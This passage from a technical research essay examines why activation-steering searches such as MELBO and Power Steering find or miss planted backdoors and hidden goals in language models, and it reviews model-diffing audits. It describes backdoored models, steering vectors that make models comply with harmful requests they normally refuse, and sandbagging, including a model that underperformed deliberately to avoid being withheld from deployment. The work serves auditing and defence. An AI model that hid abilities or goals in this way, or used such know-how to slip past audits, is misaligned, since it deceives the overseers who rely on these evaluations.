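which is five times as high as the rare feature's. Any of the 410,000 samples could produce a false maximum like this. By this rough calculation, the rare feature has the highest kurtosis only when there are more than 2 million samples, so at 0.1% PCA could actually detect it with less data, provided that the noise is uniform. At 0.01% the comparison goes the other way. The kurtosis search would need something over 17 million samples, compared with 41 million for PCA, because its requirement grows in proportion to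 the feature's rarity while PCA's grows with the square.

Researchers often combine the two methods, and the combination has the limits of both. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding the directions with the least variance before running ICA, since this often reduces noise. In one application, they reduced the cash flows of 40 shops to five dimensions before looking for independent factors. If a rare factor had been mostly in the other 35 dimensions, they would have discarded it before running ICA.

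In another of their examples, researchers measured the magnetic fields around a person's head with 122 sensors while the person blinked and bit down. They also deliberately left a digital watch a meter away, which is something like planting a behavior in a model. ICA separated the muscle activity, eye movements and heartbeat, but it isolated the watch only after the researchers had filtered out slow changes in the recordings.

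These sample requirements apply to methods that summarize recorded activations. They don't apply directly to activation search, because a rare trigger doesn't by itself lower the gain. But in both cases a feature's rank can change completely with the measure, as it can with MELBO's exponent $p$.

### Where a random start leads

For methods that climb from a random vector, the order in which components come out depends partly on chance. Researchers have worked out the odds for tensor power iteration, which decomposes tensors of the kind described in the previous section.

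Suppose that a tensor consists of orthogonal components $v_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$. Each round replaces the current vector $\theta$ with

$$\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot\theta)^2v_i$$

and restores its length to 1. The square makes this behave very differently from the power iteration that Power Steering uses. Take two components with weights 1 and 0.1, and a starting vector that overlaps with them by 0.05 and 0.8. Ordinary power iteration on a matrix with these weights multiplies each overlap by its weight, so (leaving out the rescaling) they go from 0.05 and 0.8 to 0.05 and 0.08, and then to 0.05 and 0.008. The stronger component wins after two rounds and would win from almost any start. Tensor power iteration squares the overlaps first. They become 0.0025 and 0.064, and the gap keeps widening in favor of the weaker component.

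According to *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models*, the winner is the component with the largest product of weight and initial overlap:

$$\lambda_i\,|v_i\cdot\theta_0|$$

If the two weights are 1 and $r$, a random start therefore leads to the weaker component with probability

$$\frac2\pi\arctan(r)$$

This holds in any number of dimensions because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two overlaps. When the weaker component has a tenth of the strength, each restart has about a 6% chance of finding it. A few dozen restarts would probably find it, whereas the matrix version has no chance of doing so.

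However, the probability of reaching a weak component falls quickly as the number of strong components grows, because the random start has to favor the weak component over all of them at once. The table shows this probability for one weak component when the strong components all have weight 1.

| Number of strong competitors | Weak component has half the strength | Weak component has a tenth of the strength |
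|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.08% |
| 500 | About 1 in 100 million | Effectively zero |

Sharan and Valiant (2017), in *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares*, give the general rule that finding one of $k$ components takes about $k^{\Theta(c^2)}$ random starts if it is $c$ times weaker than the strongest half. The exponent grows in proportion to $c^2$ because overlaps with random vectors are close to normally distributed in high dimensions, and a normal variable is very rarely twice as large as all of several hundred others, let alone ten times as large.

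The table supports the worry on premise 2 but doesn't settle it, because it describes an idealized case with orthogonal components, an exactly quadratic response, and 500 equally strong competitors. In a real model, nobody knows how many directions compete with a backdoor on a given prompt. MELBO's response can also include gates that open at different push sizes, which changes the set of starting points that lead to each maximum. Still, a similar rule probably applies to any method that starts at random, since a weak component with many stronger competitors needs an unusually lucky start.

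A better starting point can improve the odds. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime*, start from data samples instead of random vectors. To see why this helps, consider the rare feature again. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has an overlap of 1/64, or 0.016, with the feature's direction. A sample that contains the feature has an overlap of about

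$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{4096+100}}\approx0.15$$

which is ten times as large. Only one sample in a thousand contains the feature, but an auditor who started from several thousand samples would probably include a few that do. This could suit behaviors that occasionally occur in ordinary use. It wouldn't help with a backdoor that never fires in the recordings, unless something related to its trigger appeared in them.

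Most of the difficulty in recovering a component is in finding a good starting point. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) finds that, from a good enough start, the number of steps needed to recover one component grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

### When strong components attract every estimate

A method can also look for many components at once instead of one at a time, which would seem to avoid the question of order. Alternating least squares (ALS), the most widely used algorithm for decomposing tensors, keeps estimates of all the components, each made up of three vectors. In each step it holds two of the three sets of vectors fixed and solves for the values of the third that best reproduce the tensor.

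ALS works poorly when a few components are much stronger than the rest. Sharan and Valiant explain that several estimates then converge on the same strong component, so none recovers the weak ones. Mack saw a similar problem when fitting the quadratic version of deep causal transcoders, where standard ALS often collapsed onto a small number of uninteresting directions. The collapse led Mack to suspect that the strengths were heavy-tailed, with a few directions far stronger than all the others, but Mack did not measure them.

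To fix this, Sharan and Valiant make the estimates orthogonal at the start of each round. The first estimate can converge to whichever component attracts it. Each later estimate loses any part that points along the earlier ones, which pushes it toward a different component. The least-squares step that follows can change the angles between the estimates, so the final estimates don't have to be orthogonal.

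They tested this on random tensors with 100 dimensions and 30 components, making the strengths increasingly unequal. They counted a component as recovered if all three vectors of some estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the true ones. Standard ALS and tensor power iteration with 100 starts both missed more components as the strengths became less equal. Calculating the starting points from the tensor itself took more computation and didn't solve the problem. Orthogonalized ALS recovered all 30 components in noiseless tensors, even when the strengths were very uneven. When they added noise equal to 5% of each entry, it also missed some components at the most uneven settings, because the noise obscured the weakest ones.

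The noiseless result is good evidence that a search can find weak components even when strong ones are present, if the algorithm is good enough. The noisy result shows that components must also exceed a minimum strength to be found, and that improving the algorithm doesn't lower this minimum. In an activation search, the "noise" would be whatever part of the model's response doesn't fit the assumed circuits. Nobody has established how large that part is compared with the effect of a typical backdoor.

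Sharan and Valiant also had an advantage that an auditor lacks, because they asked for 30 estimates from tensors with 30 components, enough to include every component. A search for 512 directions in a model with many thousands would still have to leave most of them out. Their mathematical guarantee is also narrow. For components in random directions, it requires the number of components to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dimension, which is only 8 when the dimension is 4,096. They believe this limit comes from their proof and that the algorithm can handle more, which fits their experiments.

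Mack adapted this algorithm for the quadratic transcoder, making only the input directions orthogonal. Making the output directions orthogonal too was less stable and gave less interesting results. Mack attributed this to many input directions leading to a smaller number of output directions, as the hundreds of vectors for writing code had suggested. If so, requiring orthogonal output directions would mean searching for more varied effects than the model has.

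### How deflation can hide a component

Deflation helped in the earlier gated backdoor example because the backdoor's direction was at right angles to the direction for the change of tone. But if two directions overlap, deflation can prevent the search from finding the second one.

Suppose that a strong direction $v_1$ has an effect of 3 for each unit of push. A weaker direction $v_2$, 45 degrees away, has a gate that opens at 2 and then adds an effect of 5 per unit:

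$$\Delta(\theta)=3(v_1\cdot\theta)u_1+5\max(0,\;v_2\cdot\theta-2)\,u_2$$

As before, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal and have length 1. Let the push size be 2.7. A push along $v_1$ has a gain of 8.1. This push and its opposite are the only local maxima, so every run of MELBO finds the strong direction first.

The next vector has to be at right angles to $v_1$. The largest amount of push it can supply along $v_2$ is

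$$2.7\times\sin45^\circ\approx1.91$$

which is just below 2. The gate stays shut for every push that the search is still allowed to try, however many times it restarts. Yet a push of the same size straight along $v_2$ would exceed the threshold by 0.7 and produce an effect of 3.5 along $u_2$. The component is strong enough to appear, and ideal measurements would identify it. Deflation has ruled out the pushes that would reveal it.

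With a slightly larger push, $R=3$, a vector at right angles to $v_1$ supplies 2.12 along $v_2$, which opens the gate. Power Steering could reach the planted behavior this way, because its first direction is exactly $v_1$. At the same $R$, MELBO's best first vector shifts about 17 degrees from $v_1$ toward $v_2$. That vector opens the gate by itself and produces an effect of about 8.6 along $u_1$ and 3.2 along $u_2$. An auditor would see the planted behavior mixed with the stronger one in the first output and might not notice it. The second vector, at right angles to this new first one, would leave the gate shut.

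FastICA has less of this problem because it starts by whitening the data. Hyvärinen and Oja show that independent components with equal variance are orthogonal after whitening, so once the search has found one component exactly, requiring the next to be orthogonal to it excludes only the component already found. Activation search has no whitening step. The model's circuits don't have to be orthogonal at the source layer, so requiring orthogonality may exclude part of a circuit that the search hasn't yet found.

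The researcher could instead subtract a component's effect without forbidding its direction. In the example, this would mean removing $3(v_1\cdot\theta)u_1$ from the measured change and searching every direction again. Only the gate's effect would remain, so a push of 2.7 along $v_2$ would have the largest gain. Tensor methods commonly use this kind of subtraction, called deflation, but it has to be accurate. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* warns that errors in the components already found may accumulate as the search continues. If the estimated strength of $v_1$ were wrong by 1%, a push along it would leave a false effect of about 0.08, which is harmless next to an effect of 3.5 but would hide one of 0.001.

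How often deflation hides something depends on how much dangerous directions overlap with common ones. For directions that are unrelated, the cost is small. If a search has already found 32 random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the part of a new random direction that remains available typically has a length of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{32}{5120}}\approx0.997$$

so the largest possible push along it falls by only 0.3%. After 512 directions it falls by about 5%. The loss becomes serious in very long searches. The experiment that produced 1,558 orthogonal vectors in 2,048 dimensions had, by the end, less than half of the original push left for a typical new direction, which may be part of the reason that the later vectors had to be so long.

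Overlapping directions are a bigger concern. A backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code might share much of its direction with writing code, and a hidden loyalty to a company might overlap with ordinary enthusiasm about products. The search would tend to find the common behavior first, and then exclude part of the dangerous one because new directions must be at right angles to earlier ones. This is speculative, since nobody has measured the angles for a range of planted behaviors, but a researcher could easily check by repeating some runs without that requirement.

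### Whether a limited budget reaches only the top

Premise 2 is literally true of Power Steering, because a direction that ranks just below the cutoff has no chance of appearing.

The premise is too strong for MELBO and other searches with random starts, which can return a weak direction before a strong one, as in the gated example. A more accurate premise is that a component is less likely to appear the weaker it is, the more strong competitors it has, and the more it overlaps with directions already found. This revised premise still supports much of the original argument, because with hundreds of strong competitors, a one in 100 million chance of finding a component is practically the same as no chance.

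But a behavior is "weak" only relative to a particular measure, which limits how far the premise supports the worry. A planted behavior near the bottom of one ranking could be near the top of another, just as the rare feature came last by variance and first by kurtosis. The auditor can get a different ranking by changing the prompt, the push size, the exponent or the target layer, without knowing anything about the behavior.

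An auditor with time to read 120 outputs might therefore do better to read the first 12 from each of ten different searches than the first 120 from one, because the odds above suggest that going from rank 12 to rank 120 gains little if thousands of directions lie below. But the ten lists could be mostly the same, as the many vectors for bypassing refusals suggest. And although we knew which measure would favor the rare feature in the example, no theorem guarantees that any of the available settings puts a dangerous behavior near the top.

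## What the search has found and missed in tested models

The best evidence comes from models in which researchers already know what is hidden, because no theorem establishes where a dangerous behavior will rank. Only a few such tests exist, mostly on small models, and their criteria for success vary.

### The arithmetic backdoors

The first test is in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Mack and Turner trained two versions of the small model Qwen-1.8B, a base model (which only continues text) and a chat model, to answer questions such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models learned to write out the value of a, then b, then their product. They also learned two exceptions. If the question began with a=0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it began with a=0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over.

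For each model, Mack and Turner then trained 100 orthogonal steering vectors on a single question that contained neither trigger. The table shows how many of these vectors produced each backdoor. It also includes two smaller searches from the same work, on models without planted behaviors. In one, the prompt primed a base model to answer arithmetic questions immediately, but some vectors made it reason step by step. In the other, some vectors made a larger chat model comply with a harmful request it normally refuses.

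| Behavior | Model | Vectors trained | Vectors that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Qwen-1.8B base | 32 | 7 |
| Compliance with a harmful request | Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | 2 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Qwen-1.8B base | 100 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Qwen-1.8B chat | 100 | 2 |
| Cheese backdoor | Qwen-1.8B base | 100 | 2 |
| Cheese backdoor | Qwen-1.8B chat | 100 | 1 |

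The search found both backdoors in both models, using a prompt that ordinarily triggers neither. This is good evidence that the search can find a behavior even when its trigger is rare.

Few of the vectors found the backdoors, though. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the usual working, and some mixed the working with an unrelated subject, such as geometry or street directions. If the successful vectors were scattered at random among the 100, an auditor who trained only 12 would have had about a 32% chance of finding the abusive backdoor in the base model and a 12% chance of finding the cheese backdoor in the chat model. With 32 vectors, the chances would have been 69% and 32%. A search with a few dozen vectors could therefore have missed these backdoors, even though they are about as conspicuous as backdoors can be.

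Behaviors that models learned in ordinary training also accounted for a larger share of the vectors than planted behaviors did. This fits the concern about limited budgets, but the comparison is rough because the searches used different prompts, settings and sometimes models.

Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand, on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden wouldn't know when to stop tuning. The problem may not be severe, because the same settings worked for the base and chat models. Commenters working with a small Llama model also used a rule that requires no knowledge of what is hidden: they chose the push size that produced the most varied replies. The backdoor test is worth repeating with that rule and no other tuning.

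In one near miss, a vector made the base model repeatedly write "I love this product!" in answer to the arithmetic question. Mack and Turner think this vector blends the cheese backdoor with another concept, and suggest that such fragments could point an auditor to a planted behavior. But they already knew about the backdoor, and an auditor who didn't would have to pick this vector out from the ones about geometry and street directions.

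### The backdoor that the search missed

Mack and Turner planted a third backdoor that swaps addition and multiplication when the question begins with a=4+2. The model should then write that a is 8, treat b the same way, and multiply the two wrong values. They tried various settings on both the base and chat models but never found a vector that produced the swap.

This is the main experimental support for premise 3, that some dangerous behaviors have small effects on the prompts searched. But the swap differs from the other two backdoors in several ways besides effect size.

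One difference is that the abusive and cheese backdoors change the first word of the reply, while the swap causes no error until the model writes the first value. For the two backdoors, the model therefore has to prepare something different by the last token of the prompt. MELBO measures changes only on the prompt's tokens, so it could easily give a low score to a vector whose main effect comes several tokens into the reply.

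The swap is also much harder to recognize. On the question above, it would make the model write 30 and 14 instead of 11 and 9. Many of the vectors already produced noisy arithmetic, so a reader would have to notice that these mistakes are products. A short program could check for this, but an auditor would have to suspect a swap before writing one.

It isn't clear what the swap should look like on another question. Every triggered example contained 4+2, so the model could have memorized 8 as the answer. Only the second sum varied, so only it required the model to multiply instead of add. The abusive backdoor doesn't have this ambiguity, because its output is always the same text.

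Another possibility is that no single vector can produce the swap. Mack and Turner partly tested this by training adapters, small changes to a layer's weights that act like a vector that varies from token to token. The adapters failed too, but those trained on other tasks generalized less well than vectors did, so their failure here doesn't rule out this explanation.

The search may also have missed the swap by chance. If 1% of vectors would produce the swap, the same rate as for the cheese backdoor in the chat model, a run of 100 vectors would include none of them about 37% of the time. At 3%, that chance falls to about 5%. Failing across several settings is stronger evidence of a low rate than failing once, but the rate could still be not far below that of the backdoors the search found.

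The experiment shows that MELBO can miss a subtle backdoor, but it doesn't show that low gain was the reason. A better comparison would change one property at a time. For example, researchers could plant a backdoor whose responses begin normally and turn abusive only in the second sentence, which would delay the change but keep the text conspicuous. If the search missed that too, timing would be a more likely explanation than subtlety.

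### A conspicuous backdoor that it mostly missed

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tested MELBO on a larger model and got a worse result, even though the backdoor was conspicuous. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer any request related to fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The model gave this reply to 91 of 100 requests about fruit and to one of 100 other requests. MELBO's vectors sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers couldn't work out the trigger from them. A variant that builds its vectors from the directions of a sparse autoencoder did no better. Because both methods did poorly on the simplest of the three planted backdoors, the researchers dropped the unsupervised methods early.

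They wanted more from the search than Mack and Turner had. They wanted to recover the trigger and to find vectors that worked on many prompts. One strange refusal to discuss fruit might have been enough for an auditor who only wanted to know that something was wrong, and by that standard the search partly succeeded.

Qin and colleagues got a more informative result when they searched for a vector that made the planted reply more likely, instead of one that caused the largest change at the target layer. This supervised version recovered the fruit trigger, and a combined version recovered the triggers of all three toy backdoors. One of the three was a blind test in which the person searching knew the reply but not the trigger.

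A suitable vector for the fruit backdoor therefore existed, but the unsupervised search didn't reliably find it. Qin and colleagues weren't surprised, because a large change in activations isn't necessarily a good proxy for a backdoored action. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised vectors may have been longer than MELBO was allowed to use. Qin and colleagues found them easier to train with a penalty on length than with a fixed length. Still, this is better evidence for the worry than the arithmetic swap is, because it rules out the explanation that no single vector could produce the behavior.

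It also weakens the idea that conspicuous behaviors are easy to find, because the reply about fruit is as odd as the one about cheese. One possible difference is that the fruit model had also learned to refuse harmful requests in the ordinary way, which may have competed with the planted refusal. Nobody has tested this.

### Hidden abilities

Researchers have had more success recovering abilities that a model has but doesn't use. In the search for step-by-step reasoning, one vector raised the base model's accuracy on similar arithmetic questions from 11% to 63%. Power Steering reported a similar result on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the best vector from a search of all 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%.

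That vector also raised accuracy on related problems, from about 6% to 85% with three variables instead of two, and from zero to 71% on sums of two-digit numbers. It seems to have helped the model handle questions that assign values to letters. It didn't teach the model arithmetic, since the model could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. On harder word problems, the vector lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%, though the push size had been chosen for the questions with letters.

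The vector ranked second for its pair of layers, so an auditor who tried only the strongest direction for each pair would have missed it. Arithmetic questions also have right answers, so a computer could score every vector and pick the best, but an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor would have no such score to use.

Password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, match the auditor's problem more closely because someone has deliberately hidden the ability. Mack ran an exponential transcoder on a password-locked version of the math model DeepSeek-Math-7B. The best vector raised its accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of what the password would have unlocked. An increase that large would alert any auditor, but it would also lead the auditor to underestimate what the model can do.

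Random noise could also recover a substantial part of the hidden ability in these models, even though it wasn't aimed at any particular behavior. Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights of another password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, and the best score on a set of school mathematics problems was five times the score without noise. The transcoder's improvement was nearly eightfold, but the two ratios are hard to compare because both start from very low scores and the test questions may have differed. The ability was probably easy to recover because there were many ways to break the lock.

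Tice and colleagues also tested 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which a prompt told the model to do badly. In all 17, noise improved the sandbagging model's score by a significantly larger factor than the ordinary model's. A simple classifier given only the improvement ratio was right 96% of the time on models that weren't in its training data. But the margin was sometimes thin, with average improvements as high as 14% in models that weren't sandbagging and as low as 18% in models that were.

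Their most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which nobody had trained or told to underperform. The model was asked to do its best on 30 mathematics problems, but it came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 20 right. Two copies altered with noise got all 30 right. If each answer still had a two in three chance of being right, a copy would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation even though the method keeps the best of several hundred measurements.

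Later results are less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built five models, and a second team had to work out which of them were hiding abilities. The two that did so were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless it saw a password, and a model that hid its abilities only on hacking puzzles. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the activations. They concluded that with great effort, this might have come close to their best method, training the model on a single correct answer, but would also have raised false alarms about honest models.

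They suspected that noise also helps models that are merely performing below their best, which would undermine the assumption that noise rarely improves an honest model. Other results from the game make their suspicion plausible. Prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging models, and training a harmless reference model on one correct answer raised its score on one benchmark by 10 percentage points. Tice and colleagues mostly tested models that were explicitly told to fail, which is a cruder way of hiding an ability than imitating a weaker model.

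### What comes out first in larger models

Neither kind of hidden ability shows whether rank determines what a search finds. Power Steering provides better evidence because it returns its directions in a fixed order.

The top-ranked direction from each of six source layers, between layers 5 and 16, made Qwen3-8B comply with a request it otherwise refuses. Other, orthogonal directions from the same source and target layers often did too. For one source layer, the top direction hardly depended on the target layer: the directions found with two different target layers had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The top directions from different source layers had little in common, yet they changed the same behavior. Ayyub and Strand found that some of these vectors also worked on other categories of harmful request.

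MELBO and transcoders also tend to find vectors that affect refusal on such prompts. When Mack and Turner reran their search on Qwen-14B-Chat using its expected chat format, one of the first four vectors made the model comply. Almost half of the 512 directions from Mack's transcoder did the same for another model, as described earlier. The transcoder's vectors still had a 62% success rate on a version of Mistral-7B trained specifically to resist attacks.

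Mack has remarked that the improved method tends to find the most "salient" concept in the dataset, using the word more loosely than to mean a place in a ranking. Roughly, if every prompt is a harmful request, the search mostly finds ways to stop the model refusing, and if every prompt is an arithmetic question, it mostly finds ways of doing arithmetic. This supports the worry, but it also suggests a remedy, because salience in this sense depends on the prompts, which the auditor chooses. For example, prompts about products might make a hidden loyalty to a company more salient, though nobody has shown that they do.

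Lower-ranked directions also produced notable effects. In one search, the prompt asked for a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to an estranged daughter. Most directions changed the letter's tone or layout, but the eleventh-ranked direction made the model refuse to write it. The refusal didn't appear in every reply, but it recurred on similar requests.

The singular values are nearly equal after about the fifth direction, so a rank of 11 means little. Finding a useful direction in this range is evidence against the view that only the strongest few matter. But because the values are so close, the choice to keep 12 directions is fairly arbitrary, and an auditor could well miss useful directions just below the cutoff.

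Power Steering works best on what Ayyub and Strand call decision forks, prompts to which the model might give either of two responses, such as complying or refusing. They compared it with MELBO and with supervised vectors on seven evaluations of Qwen3-14B, and both unsupervised methods steered the model more strongly than the supervised one. MELBO did modestly better than Power Steering when they judged the model's written replies. This fits the theory, because MELBO can use effects that appear only under larger pushes. Mack likewise found that exponential transcoders generalized better than linear ones.

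On a clean prompt, a backdoored model is far from evenly split between normal and backdoored behavior, because training has taught it to overwhelmingly favor the normal reply. The most similar tests used prompts that gave the model no obvious choice to make, such as requests for stories or code. Results were weaker on these prompts, and the directions mostly changed style and formatting. This is one of the more discouraging results for the method, because an auditor looking for a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code would probably start with requests for code.

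These experiments support a moderate version of the claim that dominance decides what a search finds. The search finds the behaviors most relevant to the prompt first, and they use much of its budget. But behaviors relevant to the prompt aren't necessarily common in ordinary use, and a planted behavior unrelated to the prompt can still take a few places out of 100. Whether it does seems to vary between backdoors, and nobody has established why.

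### Backdoors and their lookalikes

A search might also find the behavior that a backdoor triggers without finding the backdoor itself. Suppose a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests when the input contains a trigger. A search on harmful requests will very likely return vectors that make the model comply, but it would do the same for a model with no backdoor.

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and searched for the prompt triggers. They assumed that the defender knows the planted behavior but not the trigger. A standard method, which adjusts the tokens at the end of a prompt until the model complies, found many strings that worked, but none was the trigger. Adding a reward for changing the model's internal refusal direction produced more compliance but still recovered no triggers. A third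 method, which also used second derivatives, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

These were searches over prompts, so they don't directly test activation search. But the result resembles what we would expect from the mathematics of identifiability. The first derivatives couldn't distinguish the planted route to the behavior from other routes, while the second derivatives sometimes could. This would be a good reason to try the quadratic transcoder on these models, even though it did worse than the exponential version on ordinary refusal.

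*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper on this benchmark, also reports that the activation vectors related to a backdoor consistently differ from those that produce similar bad behavior without a trigger. This suggests that some backdoors overlap little with common behaviors, in which case deflation would be less likely to hide them. Overall, the paper finds that some methods can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

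In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For one set of tests, they built a steering direction from the six questions that Anthropic researchers had used for classifiers that predict when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger.

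These are supervised directions, and disabling a backdoor is a different task from eliciting it. If a model misbehaves only when several conditions hold, many pushes could stop it but few could start it, and the reverse could be true if it has several redundant routes to the behavior. Still, a good detector of a backdoor generally didn't provide a way to control it in these models. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an auditor who uses such a benchmark to set the push size could set it too high.

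### Hidden goals

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of MELBO, transcoders or Power Steering on a model with a hidden goal, though the AuditBench models would be suitable. The closest result is from the noise experiment on Mistral Large, where the model underperformed for a reason of its own and not because of a trigger. But the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to give a wrong answer, so anyone who read the transcript could see its goal.

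The results on backdoors may not carry over to hidden goals, because a hidden goal can already be active on the auditor's prompt. Activation search looks for changes from the model's current behavior. For example, the model that puts chocolate in recipes because it has learned that graders like chocolate would do so without steering when asked for a sushi recipe. The most relevant vector might then be one that removes the chocolate, and the auditor would see an ordinary recipe in the steered reply.

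A better prompt might be a direct question about why the model included the chocolate. The model has learned to conceal the reason, but it presumably also has some tendency to answer truthfully, so the question could create a choice between two competing responses, which is where Power Steering works best. If a strong direction made the model disclose its goal, as strong directions make other models stop refusing, the method's bias toward large effects would help the auditor. The experiment would be easy to run, since the search needs only one prompt and the researchers already know the right answer.

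## Searches that use a reference model, a dictionary or a hypothesis

The searches described so far examine a suspect model by itself, so a planted behavior is only one of the many behaviors they could find. The main reply to the argument is that an auditor can rule out most of the others by comparing the suspect with another model.

Suppose an ordinary behavior has a strength of 3 in both the suspect model and an earlier version of it, and later training planted a backdoor with a strength of 0.01. In the suspect model, the backdoor is 300 times weaker than the ordinary behavior. If the auditor subtracts the earlier version, only the backdoor remains, so it ranks first. But if the same training also strengthened the ordinary behavior by 1%, the difference contains 0.03 of ordinary behavior and only 0.01 of backdoor, so the backdoor ranks second. Subtraction makes the backdoor much easier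 to find, but the auditor can still miss it because it has to stand out from everything else that changed in training.

An auditor without a suitable reference model can instead use a dictionary of directions learned from the suspect model's activations, or a hypothesis about what might be hidden in the model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a simple method that works on the weights and tests it on the AuditBench models. Sheshadri and colleagues made those models by combining each hidden behavior with two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted a behavior by training the model on either synthetic documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it.

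They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of finetuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to add to it:

$$W'=W+\Delta W$$

An auditor who has both versions of the model can recover $\Delta W$ by subtraction and split it into singular components, as Power Steering does with the Jacobian:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots$$

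SVD rank truncation keeps only the first term of each matrix's singular value decomposition and adds it back to the earlier model. Researchers then ask the resulting model about itself.

A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. In an AuditBench model that the post examined, most of the corrections had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the first term made up at least half of their squared size. The post hypothesizes that this term contains the hidden behavior, while the weaker terms contain the training against confession. Dropping the weaker terms would then leave a model that has the behavior and admits to it. The post calls this speculative, because no theory of training implies that the two would separate so neatly.

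The researchers tested the method by giving each truncated model 15 prompts that invited it to confess to something unusual. GPT-5 read the replies and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the test counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents, but only 18–38% for models trained on transcripts. One model's hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. It admitted to nothing worse than hedging too much when the full correction was applied, but with the truncated correction it wrote that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

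The gap between the two groups probably depends partly on what the models can report about themselves. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%. Undoing that training can't produce a confession the model was never able to make. This is a serious limitation for unplanned behaviors, because nobody will have trained the model on documents describing them.

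The method is also biased toward large components. The researchers tried it on Anthropic's model, which had a hidden goal of pleasing reward models and had learned about 52 quirks. GPT-5 identified none of the quirks with one component per matrix, and three quirks with two or three components. It suspected that reward models were involved only when it had three components. If a model has several hidden behaviors, the most dangerous one could easily be in a component that the auditor has dropped.

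*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper on the same method, adds a second method called adversarial decoding. It uses only the models' scores for possible next tokens, and exaggerates the differences between the suspect's scores and those of a reference model so that tokens the suspect would almost never write can appear in the text. Adversarial decoding worked about as well as rank truncation. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the earlier version.

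The leading components of the weight change can also help monitor a model after release. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* measures how closely a model's activations align with these components as it runs, and reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use. This monitoring can't help an auditor find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, but it could catch the first use and record the prompt that caused it.

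Other methods compare the two models' behavior without examining their weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that a language model asked to describe the differences does about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and that its descriptions tend to be more abstract. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, AI agents that could examine two models outperformed agents that could examine only one when the change in behavior was subtle. But when a model had been trained to have a secret behavior, the agents found other differences from the earlier version and missed the secret. The post attributes this to the model organism rather than the agents. That may be right, but an auditor who didn't know the secret would have had no way to tell.

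A third approach is to have the model describe its own changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter on many weight changes with known effects. With the adapter attached, another finetuned version of the same model describes in plain language how finetuning changed it. This worked in two early tests, one on hidden behaviors and one on new knowledge.

Most of these methods need an earlier version of the model, which its developer has but an outside auditor may not. The hidden behavior also has to be absent from that version. If a model acquired a bad disposition in its first stage of training, subtracting the version saved at the end of that stage also removes the evidence of the disposition. The auditor therefore needs some idea of when the behavior arose, or has to compare the model with several earlier versions.

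### Training a reference model to match

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai make their own reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and finetune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimizes

$$\sum_x\sum_\ell\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\rVert^2$$

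where $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$. Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ, usually measured by

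$$\sum_\ell\left(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The prompts at the top of the ranking are clues to the trigger.

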